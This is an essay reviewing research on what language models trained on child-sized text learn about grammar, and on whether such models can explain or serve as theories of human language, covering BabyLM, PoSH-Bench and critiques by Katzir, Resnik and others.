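The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests what models learn from less text. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and at most 100 million in another, and the organisers score it on BLiMP and other tests. The organisers supply a corpus of speech to children, subtitles, stories and simple encyclopaedia articles, but entrants may use their own texts.

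Bazin and colleagues compared the best entries from the first three years with related studies. The top BLiMP scores were 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual human judges agree with the benchmark's answers nearly 90 per cent of the time, and their pooled judgements agree 96 per cent of the time. The top model, GPT-BERT, learned partly by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, whereas a listener hears only the words that came before. A standard GPT-2 trained on 100 million words scored 75 per cent.

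The word limits are also looser than they look. The first two contests allowed any number of passes over the text, and since 2025 the limit has been ten, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words. The organisers defended repeated passes by arguing that people also return to their memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that this is a substantial and unjustified assumption about how children learn. The content of the training text is also a problem, because only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's was speech addressed to children.

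Training on more child-directed speech might not have helped. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues cite, GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether their 4.3 million words of training text came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that models and children compute differently, since a good model of a child should respond to the same kinds of input as children do. This evidence is weak, because research they also mention found that Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them, so children may not depend on such speech either.

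### The cases linguists care about

BLiMP covers English grammar broadly, but the argument from the poverty of the stimulus concerns a few constructions for which children supposedly hear too little evidence. Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench to test four of these:

- **Question formation:** moving the main clause's auxiliary to the front, as in the question about the crying child.
- **Reflexives:** "The boy said the girl likes herself", not "himself".
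- **Islands:** phrases from which a question word cannot move, which rules out "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?"
- **"Wanna":** "When do you wanna laugh?" is fine, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on child-like text, along with a five-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four and does not represent phrases. The table shows the percentage of minimal pairs each model got right.

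| Model and training text | Questions | Reflexives | Islands | "Wanna" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-gram, 10 million words | 51.5 | 45.4 | 55.8 | 66.8 | 54.9 |
| GPT-2 design, 10 million words | 55.0 | 53.4 | 67.9 | 64.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-2 design, 50 million words | 54.1 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 design, 100 million words | 51.9 | 73.1 | 81.5 | 92.1 | 74.7 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 40 gigabytes | 78.7 | 77.5 | 95.1 | 43.6 | 73.7 |

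Bazin and colleagues report 65 per cent for the model trained on 10 million words, slightly above Yang and colleagues' own figures. The model stays near chance on question formation, Chomsky's favourite example, however much child-like text it gets. Children apply the structural rule consistently from about four and a half. The difficulty disappears with enough text, and GPT-5.4, a far larger OpenAI model, passed 90 per cent in all nine of the benchmark's subcategories. The op-ed was right that models need much more data than children do to learn these constructions.

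Yang and colleagues also trained models on text from which they had removed every sentence that directly displays the correct rule for questions or reflexives. Such sentences are rare, but not absent as Chomsky's account would have it. Those for questions made up 0.22 per cent of the child-like corpus, or about one sentence in 450. Removing the sentences did no overall harm, as the average score at 10 million words was 63.6 per cent without them and 60.3 per cent with them. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can pick up structural rules from indirect evidence. They may be right, but on the same filtered text the five-gram model averaged 60.4 per cent, and on questions it beat the transformer by 60.7 per cent to 55.7. A model that uses only short word sequences and does not represent phrases can evidently pass many of the items, so a score of 60 per cent is poor evidence of grammar.

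Unlike Bazin and colleagues, they found that child-like text helped. At 10 million words, most of the benefit comes from "wanna", a word that hardly occurs in Wikipedia. They also list question formation among the gains, but in their own results, at every size, the transformers did better on questions after training on Wikipedia.

### The linear rule and the hierarchical one

Another kind of experiment makes the model produce a question instead of choosing between two, revealing which rule it has adopted. Yedetore and colleagues did this in 2023 with networks trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children. The networks failed to follow the hierarchical rule, according to both Bazin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues.

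Ahuja and colleagues (2025) got a better result by changing the training objective. Earlier experiments had typically trained networks only to convert one sentence into another. When the network had to predict every word of the text, as language models do, it tended to adopt the hierarchical rule. Nobody had built that rule in, so a preference for hierarchy can come from the task. Yet Yang and colleagues point out that most successes of this kind rely on artificial sentences. Their own models were also trained to predict every word, but on realistic text, and they stayed near chance on questions. This objective may be necessary, but it is apparently not enough at this scale.

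Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, traced how structure develops inside a BabyLM model, a GPT-2, by applying Boguraev and colleagues' intervention at successive points in its training. Their score is the logarithm of how far the intervention shifts the odds towards the other continuation, and they count anything above 8 as strong. For questions, the score was about 0.8 after a million tokens and 3 after 10 million, first passed 8 at around 50 million, and was 10.6 after 100 million. Transfer between questions and fronted objects ("The author, the teacher liked") was weaker, at 6.2 in one direction and 7.8 in the other.

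Desai and Nair contrast this with studies in which children show some sensitivity to displaced phrases at 18 months, and infer that children must have biases specific to language. The network does look much slower than children by that standard. But children firmly command these constructions only between three and five, and 50 million words is about what Bazin and colleagues estimate a five-year-old has encountered, so the network is roughly on time by this later standard.

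### What a shortfall or a success would prove

If models fall short when trained on about as many words as a child hears, they are missing something, but it need not be universal grammar. Children see what people are talking about, want things from them and get answers, while these models have only text. The models could also lack something general, such as a better way of learning from few examples. Bazin and colleagues think the current results do nothing to refute the poverty of the stimulus, but say the results do not establish universal grammar either.

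Yang and colleagues tried adding biases by hand. They trained one model on nested brackets before training it on English, tied another's attention to each sentence's syntax tree, and gave a third a short memory that gradually lengthened. These changes improved the models' grammar in general, but none consistently improved their performance on PoSH-Bench. If the models lacked only innate syntax, the one with trees should have clearly outperformed the others. Perhaps it had the wrong kind of syntax, since a tree for each sentence is not the same as a limit on possible rules.

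If a network reached a five-year-old's level after one pass through 50 million words, that would refute the claim that no learner could do so without inborn knowledge of language. The poverty of the stimulus argument depends on this claim. The result would not show that children learn without such knowledge, because they may learn differently from the network. Roberts also uses universal grammar to explain why the world's languages vary only within limits, and a network's success in learning English would not affect that explanation.

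## What the models can explain, and whether they help explain human language

Roberts and his co-authors based one prediction on the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". In the shorter sentence "John is too stubborn to talk", John is the one who won't talk. Adding "to" makes him the person other people would talk to. The longer sentence doesn't mention those people, and nothing follows its final "to", so listeners have to work out both who talks and to whom.

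A learner who relied on analogy could easily misread "John is too stubborn to talk to". "John ate an apple" shortens to "John ate", which means that he ate something or other. By the same pattern, "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" should shorten to "John is too stubborn to talk to", meaning that John will not talk to someone or other. Chomsky and colleagues thought a program might well make this mistake. English speakers don't, although nobody warns them against it.

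The only recorded test of "John is too stubborn to talk to" seems to be an informal one from a MetaFilter discussion of the op-ed, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"*, in which a user asked ChatGPT what the sentence means. ChatGPT correctly answered that John's stubbornness makes it difficult or impossible to communicate with him. But this is one answer from one model, and the training text may have contained the explanation, since Chomsky had discussed the sentence in his books since the 1980s. No published study appears to have tried the sentence on later models. A proper test would use many new sentences of the same form, such as "The minister is too busy to write to", and ask who would do the writing. The general worry that models misread sentences like these is reasonable, because Qwen3-14B did little better than guess who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave".

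### Drawing trees and finding rules

The op-ed's reason for expecting the error was that the programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". In *Large linguistic models* (2023), Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes tested whether models can analyse language as linguists do. In their 2025 revision, they compared OpenAI's o1, which reasons step by step before it answers, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They wrote 30 new items for each task so that no model could have memorised the answers, and three graduate students in linguistics marked the results. The table gives the percentage of items that at least two students marked correct.

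| Task | o1 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Draw both trees for an ambiguous sentence | 63 | 33 or less |
| Draw a tree with a phrase inside a phrase of the same kind | 87 | about 36 |
| Show in a tree where a displaced phrase came from | 93 | 20 to 27 |
| State where a sound rule applies | 63 | under 14 |

One ambiguous sentence was "Eliza wanted her cast out". It can mean that Eliza wanted a woman expelled, or that she wanted a cast, such as a plaster cast, removed. All four models called the sentence ambiguous, but only o1 drew syntax trees that showed why. In another task, the models had to add another nested clause to sentences such as "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". o1 produced "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented." Hardly anyone would write this, but it is grammatical.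 It means that a philosopher whom Nietzsche admired wrote prose expressing an unprecedented worldview. The marking was lenient, since the students ignored any mistake outside the skill they were checking.

A model can draw a tree just by applying a theory it has read about. The sound task is closer to explanation, because the models had to find a rule for themselves. Each item was a list of 40 words from an invented language. From one list, which included "affo", "uvvilis" and "amessi", o1 worked out that consonants like f, v and s double between vowels. The prompt named the sounds to look at, which made it easier to find what changed, but not where it changed.

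Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. They tried 26 prompts on o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released after o1. It accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb for the nurse, and "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which has no coherent meaning. Given 16 sentences to judge, it rejected all 11 bad ones but also three of the five good ones. When they asked for an unmistakably ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a bizarre but well-formed one.

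People make some of these errors too. English readers often overlook the missing verb, and linguists call sentences like the one about Beijing comparative illusions because they sound fine until you try to say what they mean. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human scores for comparison. Some of their own judgments are debatable, such as counting "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" as good English because Saul might be a prize. The failure to write an ungrammatical sentence is stronger evidence because, as they point out, a person could do so by reciting random words.

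Murphy and colleagues also told the model to pretend that "glart" names a group of alien creatures and can also mean to please. "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" then means that creatures pleased by other creatures also please creatures. The model wrongly accepted a version with one more "glarts" at the end. In 2026 Futrell and Mahowald put the same question to newer models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added that it might change if the verb assigned its roles the opposite way, as "like" does compared with "please". Futrell and Mahowald admit that they picked one of the more fanciful prompts and weren't sure of the answer themselves. We can learn little about the other 25 prompts from one retest. But one small model is also weak evidence for Murphy and colleagues' conclusion that more computing power would not readily fix such failures.

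These tests are directly relevant to the op-ed's "cannot explain" claim, which is no longer true of the best models. They provide less evidence about the grammar behind a model's ordinary sentences. Lupyan (2026), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, observes that his five-year-old speaks very well but can't draw a syntax tree. Futrell and Mahowald add that a model may use quite different mechanisms to answer questions about grammar than to write.

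The op-ed's broader charge was that such systems only predict. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, until then a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate the best solution to a task. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that the proof has a formal version for the proof checker Lean, and that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said it introduces a completely new construction. A proof gives reasons that anyone can check, so "only predict" is no longer an accurate description. However, a proof is not the causal explanation that Roberts and his co-authors had in mind, and the systems behind such results have training well beyond next-word prediction.

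### Is a language model a theory of language?

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that a large language model is a theory of human language, and a better one than Chomsky's. Language models are precise, anyone can test them on any sentence, and they became fluent without a built-in grammar, which generative linguists had thought impossible. They are also probabilistic and contain billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, but Piantadosi replied that mature sciences use such models too.

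Roni Katzir answered that large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition, because fitting data is different from explaining it. Linguists want to know, for example, why no language seems to place its negation marker after the fourth word. A model trained on English reproduces whatever patterns English has, but it doesn't explain why other patterns never occur.

Critics often support this objection with a comparison to astronomy. Ptolemy could match a planet's path by adding circles upon circles, but that method can match any path, so a good match was no evidence of why planets move as they do. Murphy and colleagues make the same point with Fourier series, sums of waves that can approximate almost any curve. The comparison leaves out the difference between what a network can represent and what it learns from a limited amount of text. A network can represent both the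 linear and the structural rule for English questions, so which one it learns depends on its biases, and the experiments with scrambled English showed that it has some. Katzir's objection doesn't depend on the comparison, though. Even if a network's biases resembled a child's, the theory would be a statement of those biases, which somebody would still have to work out.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), another reply to Piantadosi, disputes his evidence that ChatGPT had discovered that grammar is independent of meaning. His evidence was its imitations of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", but a typical one was "blue glittery unicorns jump excitedly", which describes something unlikely but isn't meaningless. Later models have improved on this. In an informal test that Lupyan reports, people found GPT-5's meaningless sentences no more meaningful than those that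 other people had written. But a model's ability to produce such a sentence doesn't explain why the sentence is grammatical.

### What a model can learn from strings of words

Bolhuis and colleagues go further than Katzir by calling the models "useless for linguistics". They argue that human language is a system inside the mind that builds hierarchical structures, whereas language models calculate probabilities over strings of words. They also contrast the 20 watts the brain uses with the 70 megawatts that one AI company's computing centre in Memphis reportedly needed.

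Futrell and Mahowald reconstruct the main argument as follows: grammar consists of structures; language models are statistical and learn from strings; Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings cannot capture grammar; therefore language models cannot capture it. They reject the conclusion because the early models Chomsky argued against tracked only short sequences of words. They add that people learn language from sound, but this doesn't mean people can represent only sounds.

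A toy grammar shows that probability and hierarchy are compatible. Suppose a noun phrase consists of "the" plus a noun with probability 0.8, and of two noun phrases joined by "by" with probability 0.2. The noun is "flower" or "bed", with equal probability. Then

$$p(\text{the flower by the bed}) = 0.2 \times (0.8 \times 0.5) \times (0.8 \times 0.5) = 0.032$$

The rule with "by" contains noun phrases, so it can apply inside its own output without limit. The grammar is therefore both recursive and probabilistic, and it assigns a probability to a string of words, as a language model does. It is an empirical question whether a trained network contains anything like this grammar, and the interventions on displaced phrases are partial evidence that it does.

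The argument from energy use is weaker. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that training one of the small models linguists typically use costs about 36 cents in electricity.

### What a model must share with its target

Futrell and Mahowald treat language models as model systems, which show how something can learn and represent grammar and so suggest hypotheses about the brain. They do not claim that the models are theories, and they think linguistic theory still offers the best account of what speakers know.

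Resnik (2026), in *Are language models models?*, accepts language models as tools but objects to calling them models. In his sense, a model has parts that correspond to parts of the real thing. Researchers study influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferrets' lungs resemble human ones, but nobody has established such a likeness between a language model and a brain. He imagines aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists within a year, and he sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Sharks and dolphins, for example, hunt similar prey by different means, since sharks sense electric fields while dolphins use echoes.

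Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks, and that different systems tend to arrive at similar solutions to hard problems. They cite artificial vision networks, which show striking parallels with the visual system. Wilcox and Newport (2026), in *LLMs as a platform for studying constraint interaction*, doubt that this applies here, because learning from 30 trillion words may be a different problem from learning from 100 million. The shark comparison also supports Resnik more than his critics. Dolphin scientists would learn from sharks what hunting requires, and perhaps that some of their assumptions about it were wrong, but they would need to study dolphins to know how dolphins hunt. Similarly, language models can show that a construction can be learned without an inborn device, but they can't show that children lack one.

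To make the comparison more exact, Millière (2026), in *Keeping it real*, proposes taking an algorithm from linguistics and testing whether changes to a network's internal activity alter its output as the algorithm predicts, including on unfamiliar kinds of sentence. A match would indicate that the algorithm is a good solution to the problem, and a mismatch might prompt linguists to reconsider the human case. This method could establish the correspondences that Resnik finds missing, but only between the network and the theory.

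Nefdt and Ladyman (2026), in *The language of real patterns*, point out that scientific models need not match their targets part for part. A model has to capture, at least roughly, what the target would do under various conditions, and scientists may use several incompatible models of one thing, as they do with the climate. A difference in size or material therefore doesn't disqualify a language model. But Nefdt and Ladyman also ask whether a language model models patterns in the sentences people produce or patterns in their minds.

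Mendívil-Giró, in the introduction that Roberts praised, chooses the first. Futrell and Mahowald see a less sharp division. They compare grammar to belief. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever thinking about it, so probably nothing in their heads corresponds to that belief, yet we can predict what they will say by assuming they hold it. Grammar could be real in the same way, in people and in networks. This is a serious proposal about what linguistic theories describe, but it can't satisfy Roberts, because a pattern that merely predicts speech is not an inborn capacity.

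### If a model's behaviour were perfect

Some models have judged sentences very differently from native speakers. *Icelandic Gender Agreement Shows LLMs' Failure to Effectively Generalise* (Ármannsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a common agreement pattern for which native speakers accepted 99 per cent of the grammatical sentences and 0.3 per cent of the ungrammatical ones. The best model, as of 2024, was right 57 per cent of the time. If a future model judged every sentence in every language exactly as native speakers do, this objection would no longer apply to it, and neither would anything Murphy and colleagues infer from mistakes with missing verbs and extra "glarts".

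Katzir's objection would still apply to a perfect model of a speaker. Murphy and colleagues quote an old remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. A perfect model of a speaker would in effect be another speaker, and linguists already have billions of speakers to study but haven't agreed on a theory of grammar. The objections of Resnik and Mendívil-Giró would also still apply, since they concern the mechanism behind the behaviour. A perfect model would help Piantadosi's case less than one might expect.

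The word "useless" is already hard to defend, because networks allow experiments that no one may perform on children. For example, anyone with a modest computer can train a network on English with every relative clause removed, repeat the experiment many times, and examine the network's internal workings.

Even a model that matched adult judgements perfectly might not have learned language as a child does, and the op-ed compared models mainly with children. In another reply to Futrell and Mahowald, McDermott-Hinman and Feiman (2026) note that children's early words are mostly names for concrete things, whereas models begin with "the", full stops and commas. Children also add to the language they receive. At a school for the deaf in Nicaragua, successive groups of pupils turned a rudimentary system of signs into a full language, with structure that none of them had seen in their input. There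 is no obvious reason to expect this of a network that learns to reproduce its training text, but researchers could test for it by training networks on a rudimentary language and checking whether the networks enrich it as the pupils did. If a network did so, Bolhuis and colleagues would lose much of their argument from acquisition, though they would still have the argument from the difference in mechanism.

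### Competence, likeness and understanding

Using language competently, using it the way humans do, and understanding what people say are three different things. In much of the public argument about AI, people infer one from another without support.

Resnik uses the term "argument from amazingness" for the inference that the models must work as we do because they do something so human so well. His example of the aliens gives us good reason to reject it. Futrell and Mahowald expect convergence, which is a more careful argument of the same kind, but it needs evidence in each case.

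Whether competence implies understanding is harder to assess. Futrell and Mahowald find it difficult to maintain that models that hold long, coherent conversations understand nothing at all. Lupyan quotes the opposite view from Bender and Hanna, who wrote in 2025 that the models manipulate the form of language "with neither understanding nor communicative intent". Grammatical competence alone is clearly not enough, since McDermott-Hinman and Feiman report that in training, models produce correct complex syntax early and sentences that make sense only much later, the reverse of what children do. But for Lupyan, using language involves more than grammar, including working out what people think and getting them to cooperate.

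Suppose you tell a chatbot that John is too stubborn to talk to, and it suggests asking his sister to approach him. It has identified who would talk to whom and drawn a sensible conclusion. If understanding means doing this reliably, tests can show whether a model has it, and current models have a good deal of it. If understanding also requires an intention to communicate, as Bender and Hanna's phrase suggests, the chatbot's answer doesn't prove that it has one. Better test scores will not settle which definition people should use.

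Bolhuis and colleagues write that a language model may quack like a duck but isn't one, and that it doesn't build the structures that determine meaning in human language. Lupyan recalls a short story in which bears discover fire. You could insist that bears can't control fire, so theirs must be fake, or you could conclude that you were wrong about bears. Being a duck depends on ancestry and anatomy, but nobody has shown that understanding depends on a humanlike mechanism. If Resnik's aliens answered every question sensibly and acted on what they heard, their unfamiliar brains would be a poor reason to decide that they had understood nothing. Their understanding also wouldn't be evidence against universal grammar in human children.
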